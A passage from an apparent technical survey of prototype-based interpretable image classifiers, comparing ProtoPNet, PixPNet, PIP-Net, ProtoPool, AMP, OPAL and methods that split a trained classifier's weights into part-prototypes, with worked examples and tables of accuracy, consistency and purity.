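One remedy covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. The other passes each training photograph through the network again with everything outside the box masked, and penalises differences between the two activation maps. This second pass adds about 40% to the training time. ProtoPNet lost no accuracy with both remedies, and with masking alone its accuracy rose to 78.6%. The remedies did little for ProtoPool. Where they work, they reduce accuracy much less than Hoffmann and colleagues' adversarial training does, though they address a narrower fault.

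### PixPNet's smaller receptive fields

Training can discourage a network from using distant pixels, but a stronger attack might still find some that matter. Carmichael and colleagues' model, PixPNet, rules out the influence of distant pixels by taking the embedding from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each cell can depend on only a limited part of the photograph. An algorithm traces each cell back through the network to find its exact receptive field.

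PixPNet also draws its heat maps differently, assigning each cell's score to all the pixels in the cell's receptive field instead of enlarging the grid. Where fields overlap, a pixel gets the highest of the scores. The map therefore marks every pixel that could have influenced the match.

To compare the two kinds of map, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the real photograph pixel by pixel, beginning with the map's highest-ranked pixels. They measured how much of the photograph they had to restore before the prototype regained its original score, with a smaller amount indicating a better map. The accuracies below are for full CUB photographs.

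| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

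The enlarged grid does very badly. With VGG-19 at the fourth pooling layer, it ranked some of the necessary pixels almost last. One reason may be that its smooth colours look more precise than the grid is, and pixels at the edge of a receptive field get a low rank even though the cell uses them.

A version of PixPNet whose receptive field covers the whole photograph reached 81.8% accuracy. With a field covering 9.7% of the photograph, about the area of a 70-by-70-pixel square, accuracy was 6.4 points lower. The backbones also differ, so the receptive field may not account for all of the drop. A model with a field of 33.5% reached 78.1%, so more than half of the drop has occurred by that size.

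PixPNet also replaces ProtoPNet's trained classification head with a plain sum of each species' ten scores, so the explanation of one species' logit has ten elements. A ProtoPNet explanation would have 4,000 if it included all 2,000 scores and their weights for that species.

This design guarantees that PixPNet compares small patches when it uses a head prototype, but it doesn't make the comparison more like a person's. Someone could still alter the pixels within a receptive field, and small patches contain compression artefacts just as large ones do.

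### Consistency and stability

The attacks above test worst-case conditions. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for more ordinary conditions, using CUB's labels for body parts. Willard and colleagues later included these scores in their measure of prototype quality.

To calculate the consistency score, one draws a box of 72 by 72 pixels at the prototype's match in each test photograph of its species. For every body part, one then calculates how often it lies inside the box when it is visible. A prototype is consistent if this share reaches 80% for at least one part, and the score is the percentage of consistent prototypes. If the beak is visible in 25 photographs and lies inside the box in 21 of them, the share is 84% and the prototype is consistent. With 19 photographs, the share would be 76%, and the prototype would not be consistent unless another part reached 80%.

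The stability score is the percentage of photographs in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to them. This percentage is averaged over all prototypes.

Carmichael and colleagues list a consistency of 24.9 and a stability of 58.9 for ProtoPNet, and 63.1 and 66.1 for TesNet. PixPNet with the 9.7% field scored 66.9 and 45.0, so its prototypes match one body part more reliably, but their matches change more easily under noise. Small differences are meaningless because the figures for the older models come from cropped photographs and other backbones. ProtoPNet's consistency is still strikingly low, since three quarters of its prototypes don't match any single body part in at least 80% of the photographs showing that part.

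Both scores measure where a prototype matches the image but not what caused the match, so a prototype that responds to compression artefacts on the bird's head could score perfectly. The box also has a fixed size, even when the receptive field covers the whole picture, and it is large enough to contain several neighbouring parts, such as the beak, forehead and eye. Carmichael and colleagues use the scores for comparison but call them imperfect.

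### How many matches guarantee a prediction

The few matches shown to the user might not determine the label, even if every match looks right and is in the right place. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* gives a method for calculating how many matches are needed to determine it. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the embedding such that every input for which they hold gets the same label.

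The paper's penguin example is small enough to work through. A photograph has the following scores, and the network multiplies them by the weights for two species:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

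The emperor penguin gets 47 points and the royal penguin 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the explanation shows only the best match, the user learns only that the royal beak scores 8 and that no other prototype scores higher. Another photograph might score 6 on the emperor beak and 7 on the emperor neck patch, with the other scores unchanged. The explanation would be the same, but the network would predict an emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115.

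Adding the next-best match solves the problem. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, the worst case for the royal penguin is that the emperor beak and the belly also score 3 and the crest scores 0. The royal penguin still wins, with 95 points to the emperor's 81. These two matches are therefore enough to guarantee the prediction, even though the second is evidence against it.

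For a real ProtoPNet, the algorithm lists the matches from the highest score down and stops when no combination of the remaining scores could change the predicted class. The paper reports results for one trained model per dataset, each starting with ten prototypes per class. On CUB, the list contained 239 matches on average, while ProtoPNet usually shows ten. The averages were 25 for Stanford Cars, 78 for a dataset of pet breeds and 9 for MNIST.

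The lists are long mainly because of the competing classes. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others, and the predicted species has all ten of its prototypes on the list, with a total score of 20. A rival species with none of its ten prototypes on the list could have a total of up to ten times the lowest listed score. To rule out that rival, the list has to continue until the scores fall below 2, and with 200 bird species, many prototypes may score more than that.

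The paper concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for its models are misleading, which is too strong for Stanford Cars. Correctly classified photographs there needed 12.3 matches on average, so many may have needed ten or fewer. The guarantee is also cautious because it covers every combination of scores within the limits, including ones that no photograph could produce, so a shorter list might be enough for all real photographs.

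The geometry of the embedding rules out some combinations of distances. A cell very close to one prototype can't also be close to a second prototype that is far from the first. In this version, each fact in the explanation is the distance between one cell and one prototype. Correctly classified CUB photographs needed 671 facts on average, while incorrectly classified ones needed all 98,000. The simple lists were also longer for errors, with 352 matches compared with 217 for correct predictions. The paper suggests using the length of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty, although the gap between the top two class scores may provide similar information with much less computation.

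Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to models with other similarity measures. These are the results for lists of the best matches on CUB:

| Model | Accuracy | Matches needed | Share of the model's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 16% |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
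| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

A list of 18 matches is short enough to read. Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's result to its classification head, which has no negative weights and does not use most prototypes for any given species. The number of matches varies widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net and 156 for TesNet. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On photographs of flowers, TesNet needed 295 matches and ProtoPNet 199.

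These guarantees take the prototype scores as given. If imperceptible noise moves a head match to the stomach, or if compression produces a high score, the list can still be a valid proof that the scores imply the label, but it doesn't show whether the scores are related to the parts in the pictures.

### Which of these faults affect retrieval?

Post-hoc retrieval also relies on similarity between embeddings, so small changes to a photograph can alter which training examples it returns. Papernot and McDaniel's attack on Deep k-NN worked much like Hoffmann and colleagues' attack, by imitating the early-layer outputs of another class.

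With ordinary retrieval, the explanation can change even when every logit stays the same. In the earlier example with a woodpecker, a sparrow and foliage, the input's embedding was (2, 1, 3), the head gave the third number zero weight, and the nearest training example was the sparrow at (1, 2, 3). If noise changes the embedding to (2, 1, 0), both logits stay the same. The sparrow is now 3.32 away and the woodpecker, at (3, 2, 1), is 1.73 away, so the search returns the woodpecker. In ProtoPNet, a change in a prototype's highest score also changes at least one logit, unless all of that prototype's weights are zero. Comparing contributions, as twin systems do, prevents this particular failure because the third number contributes nothing.

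Compression artefacts would probably make the explanations from both kinds of method misleading. A backbone that has learned to use the artefacts is likely to place compressed photographs close together, and the user would see similar birds without noticing that the photographs are also compressed. Measures that include the classification head wouldn't help, since the artefacts do influence the decision. With either kind of method, a developer can look up where the source photographs came from. If all the matches for a species come from one compressed collection, the developer has a reason to test the network on copies without the artefacts.

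A search that returns whole photographs avoids the location problem because it doesn't indicate where the similarity lies. Methods that highlight a region, such as Kenny and Keane's, do have this problem, because the highlighted feature can also depend on pixels well outside that region.

Retrieval has a more serious problem with sufficiency. A long enough list of ProtoPNet's matches always guarantees the label, but no number of retrieved neighbours can guarantee an ordinary network's label, because its head doesn't use them.

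## PIP-Net and its successors: fewer and more distinct part-prototypes

ProtoPNet gives each bird species ten prototypes of its own, or 2,000 in total for CUB, and many of them are redundant. Prototypes for different species may show almost the same yellow breast, and several prototypes for one species may all show the same head. Sharing prototypes between species reduces the total number. Repetition within a species (prototype collapse) is harder to prevent because training the model to classify encourages it.

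### ProtoPool's shared prototypes

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which all 200 species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and each slot has a probability for every prototype in the pool, starting at about 0.005. A slot's score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by these probabilities, so gradient descent can change which prototypes a species uses. The Gumbel-Softmax function adds random noise to the choice early in training and later pushes each slot towards a single prototype.

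ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average score over the photograph from its highest score, so a prototype that matches the background everywhere scores low. In one of the paper's examples, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes of yellow feathers, so users can see what the two species have in common. Each species also has three prototypes of its own for the head and wings.

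With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.5% for ProtoPNet and 82.7% for TesNet, which both use at least eight times as many prototypes. Its often-quoted 85.5% comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Accuracy with that network fell to 82.4% without a loss term that penalises two slots of a species for choosing the same prototype. The loss term doesn't discourage the slots from choosing two nearly identical prototypes instead of, for example, a head and a wing.

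### How PIP-Net assigns patches

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) argue in *PIP-Net* that earlier models rely too much on class labels. Suppose a network has to separate pictures that contain a sun or a dog from pictures that contain neither. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes, so a single prototype may represent both the sun and the dog. The classifier would be accurate, but a person couldn't say what the prototype means.

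In PIP-Net, each number in a cell of the backbone's output grid stands for one prototype, so the network stores no prototype vectors. It can have up to 768 prototypes with the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone and 2,048 with ResNet-50. A softmax within each cell turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a cell can be 90% "beak" and 10% "eye" but can't fully match both. The network then takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the photograph as its presence score. Nauta and colleagues also made the grid finer, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells instead of 7 by 7.

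For the first ten epochs, PIP-Net learns its prototypes without using the labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, choosing alterations after which people would still consider the copies similar, and compares the same cell in both. If *z*′ and *z*″ are the two lists of shares, then

alignment loss = −average log(*z*′ · *z*″).

With two prototypes, if one copy has shares of (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.8, 0.2), their inner product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both copies have shares of (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly, but the loss is 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when both copies assign the cell entirely to the same prototype, so it rewards clear assignments as well as agreement.

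The network could achieve this by assigning every cell of every photograph to one prototype. A second loss prevents that. For each prototype, it adds up the presence scores *p* over a batch of photographs:

tanh loss = −average log(tanh(Σ *p*) + ε),

where the average runs over the prototypes and ε is a tiny constant. A prototype with a total of 0.1 adds 2.31 to the sum being averaged, one with a total of 1 adds 0.27, and one with a total of 10 adds practically nothing. Every prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch, but a common one, such as sky, can appear far more often than a rare one.

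### Scoring and abstaining

In the second phase, which takes 60 epochs, the network also learns from the labels. The classification head multiplies the presence scores by weights that can't be negative and adds them up, so a prototype can only count in favour of a species. When classifying new photographs, PIP-Net uses this total *s* directly. During training it uses

*o* = log(*s*² + 1)

before the final softmax. The paper gives an example in which three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax would give the second class 98.3%, and the network would have little reason to reduce the other two scores. With the logarithm, each class's probability is its share of the total of *s*² + 1, so the second class gets only 84.6%. To get closer to 100%, the network has to remove weights that help the wrong classes. This leaves over 99% of the weights at zero.

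The formula also maps a score of zero to zero. If a photograph contains none of the prototypes that matter to any species, all the scores are close to zero and PIP-Net can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of photographs from the dataset it was trained on. The bird model then accepted 8.1% of pet photographs and 1.1% of car photographs, while the pet model accepted 12.9% of bird photographs. A bird species missing from the training set would be a much harder test, because it might share its head and wing prototypes with familiar species and get a high score.

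| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Per photograph, all classes | Per photograph, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 4 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 5 |
| Stanford Cars, ConvNeXt | 88.2% | 515 | 9 | 4 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 669 | 11 | 4 |
| Oxford Pets, ConvNeXt | 92.0% | 172 | 4 | 2 |
| Oxford Pets, ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 346 | 8 | 5 |

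The counts per photograph include only prototypes with a non-zero weight and a presence score above 0.1. Based on its share of non-zero weights, the CUB model with ConvNeXt uses about five prototypes per species and links each prototype to about two species.

The accuracy loss depends on the dataset. In a later comparison, an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny reached 84.2% on CUB, so PIP-Net loses no accuracy there, but on photographs of dog breeds PIP-Net reached 80.8% and ConvNeXt-tiny 85.3%. On PartImageNet, with 158 classes of more varied objects, Nauta and colleagues report 85% for PIP-Net and 91% for the black-box counterpart, without much tuning. PIP-Net also detects only whether a prototype is present, so it can't separate classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs.

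In PIP-Net, a prototype is one output of the backbone, illustrated by the training patches for which that output is highest. These patches show what the network responds to, but the network doesn't compare new photographs with them, so they are less directly connected to its computation than ProtoPNet's projected patches are.

### Purity

To test whether a prototype consistently matches one body part, Nauta and colleagues take the ten photographs that match it best and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch around each match. Purity is the share of these patches that contain the centre of the same part. If nine of the ten contain the left eye, the purity is 0.9.

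| Model on CUB | Backbone | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net before training on labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

The fair comparison of purity is 0.65 for PIP-Net against 0.46 for ProtoPNet, because the rest of PIP-Net's lead comes with a backbone that the other models didn't use. PIP-Net's purity rises from 0.60 to 0.93 once the network trains on the labels, so they seem to help more than one would expect from the paper's argument about the sun and the dog. Some of that rise may be due to selection, if prototypes of leaves and sky lose their weights and drop out of the average.

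Low purity isn't always a fault. A prototype for anything bright blue matches many parts but is easy to understand. Prototypes can also be pure but redundant, since five that all match the beak would each have a purity of 1.

### Three models under one protocol

The reported results for PIP-Net, ProtoPool and ProtoPNet come from different backbones, pretraining and data. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained all three with the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and a 7 by 7 grid. They used about half of the photographs for training and 30% for testing, and averaged four runs. They split NICO, a set of animal photographs, so that the backgrounds differ between training and testing.

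| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | NICO | Prototypes in use, CUB | Active per photograph, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 858 | 68 |

PIP-Net came first on all three datasets, even though the coarser grid removed one of its features. When the models had to predict many visible attributes of an animal at once, PIP-Net reached 62.4% accuracy, against 46.3% for ProtoPool and 43.9% for ProtoPNet. ProtoPool's advantage on CUB disappeared, which suggests that its published accuracy depended heavily on the iNaturalist pretraining. All the figures are lower than in the original papers, but Schlinge and colleagues expected this and wanted to see which properties remain when training is less than ideal.

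The 68 active prototypes for PIP-Net are consistent with the 12 in Nauta and colleagues' results, because Schlinge and colleagues count every prototype whose score exceeds a tenth of the highest score, even if it has no weight. By this count, PIP-Net isn't always the most compact model. On NICO it had 71 active prototypes per photograph, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool.

Schlinge and colleagues also measured the distance between the activation peaks of the five strongest prototypes in a photograph, and how much the prototypes' embeddings differ. PIP-Net's locations were almost perfectly separate, while ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's embeddings were crowded together. PIP-Net's separation is partly due to its softmax, which makes prototypes compete for each cell. Its highlighted regions also covered more background than ProtoPNet's, so some of the variety may be branches and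 sky. Removing ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes lowered its accuracy on CUB by about one percentage point and hardly changed how much background the rest covered.

### Why training for classification makes prototypes alike

The clay-coloured sparrow from the ProtoPNet example shows how duplicate prototypes can lower a network's classification loss. The head prototypes supplied 2.507 of its 3.153 lead over the Brewer's sparrow, and the wing prototypes supplied the rest. If both species' wing prototypes were replaced with copies of their head prototypes, the lead would grow to 5.014 and the loss for this photograph would fall from 0.042 to 0.007. The loss doesn't reward the network for also using the wing, so several prototypes tend to end up on whichever part separates the species best.

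Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, offer a more general explanation based on neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class shrink towards their average late in training, while the averages of different classes spread as far apart as possible. Training pulls a species' prototypes towards its patches, so if those patches all end up at nearly the same point, the prototypes do too. Jia and colleagues call this outcome a geometric inevitability.

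Jia and colleagues make too strong a claim when they extend neural collapse, which researchers described for the embedding of a whole image, to every cell of the grid. If this extension held exactly, the network couldn't distinguish a beak from the sky behind it, and the activation maps would be flat. It seems more plausible that training pushes networks toward this state without their reaching it.

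In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), Zhu, Fan and colleagues show this pressure more directly. They scored each species' prototypes on how little their highlighted regions overlap. With a frozen backbone, the score was 96.1%. When they held the prototypes fixed and trained added layers of the backbone for classification alone, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.8%, but the score fell to 80.4%. Since the prototypes were fixed, changes in the embeddings must have made different prototypes match the same places.

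### Clustering patches

Zhu and colleagues address this by finding the prototypes before any training for classification. They start from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled photographs, whose embeddings separate object parts fairly well. For each species, they discard the background patches and sort the rest into a few clusters, usually three or five. Each patch goes to one cluster, and the clusters must be about equal in size. Without these constraints, accuracy was only 9.3%. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in its cluster, which is why the paper calls it non-parametric.

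They then freeze the prototypes and train the added layers, with an extra loss that keeps each patch close to its own prototype and away from the species' other prototypes. This brought the overlap score back up to 96.7%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 91.0%.

The score, which they call distinctiveness, is based on a box around the strongest match of each prototype. For two boxes, the overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and

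distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap over all pairs of prototypes.

The boxes are 56 pixels wide, a quarter of the photograph's width. The table shows results with five prototypes per species and the same DINOv2 backbone. Huang and colleagues designed the EvalProtoPNet model for higher consistency and stability.

| Model | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 1.3% | 88.2% |
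| EvalProtoPNet | 72.1% | 67.8% | 90.1% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 29.3% | 89.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5% | 66.4% | 90.8% |

The gain in distinctiveness doesn't reduce accuracy relative to the other prototype models. The comparison includes no ordinary classifier on the same backbone, so it doesn't measure the total accuracy lost by using prototypes. ProtoPNet's collapse is drastic here, but its accuracy is still 88.2%, so the collapse is hard to detect from accuracy alone.

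Prototypes could also score well by highlighting different parts of the background, so Zhu and colleagues measure comprehensiveness, which compares the combined highlighted area with the outline of the bird. At the lowest of three thresholds for what counts as highlighted, their model scored 73.6%, TesNet 43.2% and ProtoPNet 7.5%. The method assumes that clusters should be equally large, which is doubtful because a belly fills many more patches than a beak. It may therefore split the belly in two or put the beak in a cluster with its surroundings.

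### Orthonormal prototypes

Jia and colleagues instead make duplicates mathematically impossible. In their model, AMP, the prototypes of a species are the columns of a matrix *U* with

*U*ᵀ*U* = *I*.

Every prototype then has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The set of all matrices *U* with this property is the Stiefel manifold, and the training procedure moves *U* back onto this manifold after every step. A patch *f* matches prototype *u* with a score of (*u*ᵀ*f*)², and the species' logit is the weighted sum of each prototype's highest score. Training also subtracts a small amount from every weight at each step and sets the weight to zero if it would become negative, which removes unneeded prototypes. Each species starts with ten prototypes, but most CUB photographs use only three.

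Making the prototypes orthogonal keeps them distinct but doesn't determine what each one represents. Suppose a patch has the embedding (2, 1) and each prototype's score is the squared projection of the embedding onto it. Prototypes along the two axes score 4 and 1, for a total of 5. If we rotate both prototypes by 45 degrees, they score 4.5 and 0.5, which is still 5 in total. With equal weights, the total for a patch is the same for every rotation, so it gives the network no reason to align one prototype with the head and the other with the wing. Jia and colleagues therefore add two losses, one that concentrates each activation map in a small area and one that penalises overlap between maps.

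With the iNaturalist-pretrained ResNet-50, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy on cropped CUB photographs, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network. Without the orthonormal constraint, accuracy fell to 85.2% and consistency fell from 76.8 to 65.0. These results suggest the constraint is useful, but they don't measure how many prototypes coincide. The most direct evidence on diversity is a study in which 50 people rated how distinct the highlighted regions were, and AMP scored higher than ProtoPNet and TesNet.

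### OPAL

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) also uses orthonormal prototypes but fixes them in advance. It gives each species five outputs of its own, 1,000 in total for CUB, and treats each output's coordinate axis as a prototype. As in PIP-Net, the network applies a softmax across the outputs in each cell, then keeps each output's highest value across cells. It scales the resulting vector to length 1 and picks the species with the closest anchor, a vector with equal values in that species' five positions and zeros elsewhere.

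Measuring similarity to the anchor rewards the network for using all five of a species' outputs. If these outputs form a vector of length *r*, its similarity to the anchor is *r* when the five values are equal, but only *r*/√5, or about 0.45*r*, when only one is nonzero. The model trains in a single stage with the ordinary classification loss.

Five equal values can still come from one spot. Carretero and colleagues measure this with

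spatial collapse = 1 − (number of different peak cells − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1).

On CUB, the average was 77.3% without the softmax and 1.7% with it, that is, about 1.9 and 4.9 different cells for five prototypes. Orthonormality alone therefore didn't prevent collapse. In AMP the constraint applies to the vectors that the network compares with patches, but in OPAL it applies only to the output axes, so the learned filters that feed two of those outputs can be almost identical.

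Competition between outputs raised accuracy on CUB from 82.0% to 85.6% and on Stanford Cars from 85.5% to 90.3%, but lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the pet and dog datasets. OPAL matched or beat its black-box counterpart in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and dataset, and its accuracy was 2.9 points higher on average across all 45. Some of that lead probably comes from weak counterparts, since the ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 72.6% on cropped CUB photographs, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 82.3% for the smaller ResNet-34. Carretero and colleagues trained every network with the same settings, which may have suited OPAL better than the black-box networks.

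### Are the prototypes distinct to a viewer?

The diversity measures mostly reflect where prototypes match. If two of Zhu and colleagues' 56-pixel boxes lie on the beak and the eye, 14 pixels apart horizontally, they overlap by 60% and have a distinctiveness of only 40%, even though they mark different parts. Two boxes 56 pixels apart on the same plain grey belly score 100%. OPAL's measure is even easier to satisfy, because neighbouring cells count as different. Prototypes that respond to different features can also peak at the same place, for example if one responds to the colour of a crown and another to its shape.

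Prototypes that are distinct within each photograph may change their meaning between photographs. ProtoPool has a distinctiveness of 89.6% but a consistency of only 29.3%, so most of its prototypes don't keep to one body part. A viewer would see five separate regions but couldn't learn what each prototype stands for. A better test on CUB would count how many different labelled parts a species' prototypes reliably match. This would catch both the five pure beak prototypes and the two patches of belly, although it would still miss colours and textures.

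Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers, 42 of them on images, and identified the quality and number of prototypes as the main open problem. They also criticised the narrow range of tasks and the lack of standard evaluation. ProtoPNet's consistency on CUB, for example, is 1.3 in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, 24.9 in Carmichael and colleagues' and 56.0 in Jia and colleagues'. The backbones and settings differ, but the range is so wide that a new model's lead in one paper can't be assumed to hold in another.

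Human ratings avoid some of these problems, but Jia and colleagues' raters judged whether regions looked distinct, which people can do without knowing what the network responds to. If two prototypes highlight a wing and a tail but both respond to the same compression artefacts, a viewer would count two reasons for the prediction when there is only one.

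## Splitting a trained classifier into part-prototypes

PIP-Net, AMP and OPAL all need special training to produce part-prototypes. Tan and colleagues instead take an ordinary, already trained classifier and split each class's weight vector into a few part-prototypes that add up to it. EPIC, a later method, transforms the whole embedding and adjusts the head to match. Neither method changes any prediction, so both avoid the loss of accuracy that affects many part-prototype networks. This also means that accuracy can't show whether their prototypes describe the model well.

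### From patches to prototypes

With a ResNet-34 backbone, an ordinary bird classifier turns each photograph into a grid of cells with 512 numbers each. For one species, the method stacks the vectors from all the cells of its training photographs into a matrix *F*, with one row per cell. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product approximates *F*:

*F* ≈ *E P*, with no negative numbers in *E* or *P*.

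This is non-negative matrix factorisation. The rows of *P* are the initial prototypes *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and *E* lists how much of each prototype every cell contains. The factorisation can add prototypes but never subtract them, so one can't cancel out another, and in practice each tends to represent a separate part. The factorisation needs no part labels. On CUB, three prototypes per species correspond to the head, wing and belly. Using five adds the legs and breast, and using ten adds finer parts such as the throat and tail. A developer can change the number of prototypes without retraining the network.

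So far, the method has described what the photographs of a species contain but hasn't used the species' weight vector *v*. The next step scales the prototypes so that their sum comes as close as possible to *v*, by choosing the coefficients α that minimise

‖*v* − (α₁*p*₁ + … + αₖ*p*ₖ)‖².

Three vectors can rarely reproduce 512 numbers exactly, so they leave a residual *R*. The last step divides *R* into *k* pieces and adds one to each scaled prototype. The final prototypes are α₁*p*₁ + *r*₁, α₂*p*₂ + *r*₂ and so on, where the pieces *r* add up to *R*.

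Tan and colleagues look for pieces of the residual that respond to the same places in the photographs as the initial prototypes. Dividing the residual in proportion to the coefficients might make a prototype respond to unrelated parts of the picture. For each prototype, they compare the heat maps of *p*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ over the species' photographs, after rescaling both so that only relative brightness counts, and minimise the total squared difference.

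The search for these pieces uses the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no derivatives and usually moves one corner of a geometric figure per step. It stops after at most 100 steps. With three prototypes of 512 numbers each, there are 1,024 numbers to choose, so the figure has 1,025 corners. The result is therefore probably close to where the search began.

The final prototypes add up to *v* no matter how well the search goes. Each logit is linear in *v*, so it stays the same and equals the sum of the prototypes' contributions.

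### An example with a leftover feature

Let *v* = (2, 1, 0.5), and let the factorisation find a head prototype *p*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a wing prototype *p*₂ = (0, 1, 0). The best coefficients are 2 and 1, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). Splitting the residual equally between the two prototypes gives final prototypes of (2, 0, 0.25) and (0, 1, 0.25). The table shows the scores for two patches before averaging over the grid.

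| Patch | Head, before residual | Wing, before residual | Head, final | Wing, final | Score with *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The patch (0, 0, 4) has nothing in common with either initial prototype, but it adds 1 to the score of each final one. On the head prototype's heat map, it is as bright as the patch (0.5, 0, 0), which contains a little of the head feature. To a user, the two patches would seem to match the head equally well.

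Other ways of dividing the residual give different explanations for the same prediction, but the scores for the patch (0, 0, 4) always add up to 2. If the head prototype receives the whole residual, the patch scores 2 on the head and 0 on the wing. If the head receives (0, 0, 10) and the wing (0, 0, −9.5), the scores are 40 and −38.

### What the prototypes explain without the residual

How much this matters depends on how much the residual contributes. Tan and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy with the scaled initial prototypes alone and with the residual added. They tested ResNet-34, a vision transformer (ViT-Base), and CoC-Tiny, a network that treats an image as a set of points.

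| Prototypes per class | ResNet-34 | ViT-Base | CoC-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, without residual | 16.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| 5, without residual | 20.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| 10, without residual | 28.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Any number, with residual | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With three prototypes per class, adding the residual *R* contributes 58.7 of the ResNet-34 classifier's 75.1 percentage points of accuracy. This gain comes from features that the initial prototypes don't represent. Because scaling is a least-squares fit, *R* is orthogonal to every initial prototype. If we write a patch as a linear combination of the initial prototypes plus a remainder, only the remainder contributes to the patch's inner product with *R*. In the example, the patch (0, 0, 4) consists entirely of this remainder.

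The initial prototypes could account for a large part of each logit despite the drop to 16.4%. Choosing among 1,000 classes often depends on small differences, for instance between two dog breeds with similar fur. The factorisation finds what the photographs of one class have in common, and similar classes may share much of that, so the prototypes could be poor at separating them. A user who asks why the network chose one breed over another wants to know about the small differences, which seem to lie mostly in the residual.

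Tan and colleagues see the last step as moving the prototypes to more discriminative places while preserving their meaning. Their results on CUB give this some support, since the final prototypes evidently still point to sensible places. They were far more consistent (landing on the same body part across photographs) and stable (landing on the same part under noise) than prototypes given a proportional share of the residual. With five or ten prototypes per species, they even did better than the initial ones.

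It is less clear what the prototypes respond to in those places. The method matches heat maps, so if a feature usually appears near the head, its weight will tend to go to the head prototype, whatever the feature detects. The user sees a row of highlighted heads, but the network may be using the colour of the throat or the blurred leaves behind the bird. This is an example of the concern in *DGPExplainer* that prototypes may be artifacts of the extraction method.

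A more transparent option would be to keep the residual as a separate item:

*v* = α₁*p*₁ + … + αₖ*p*ₖ + *R*.

This sum is just as exact. For the patch (0, 0, 4), it would list 0 for the head, 0 for the wing and 2 for "not explained by these prototypes". The user would know how much of the logit the prototypes leave out, and a developer could add prototypes until that share was acceptably small. The explanation would look less complete, but the original prototypes would keep their meaning.

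### Results on CUB and ImageNet

On CUB, Tan and colleagues used three prototypes per species and compared them with the prototypes of six part-prototype networks. For each measure, the table gives the best result among those six networks. "Eval" stands for EvalProtoPNet.

| Backbone | Consistency: split head / best rival | Stability: split head / best rival | Accuracy: split head / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
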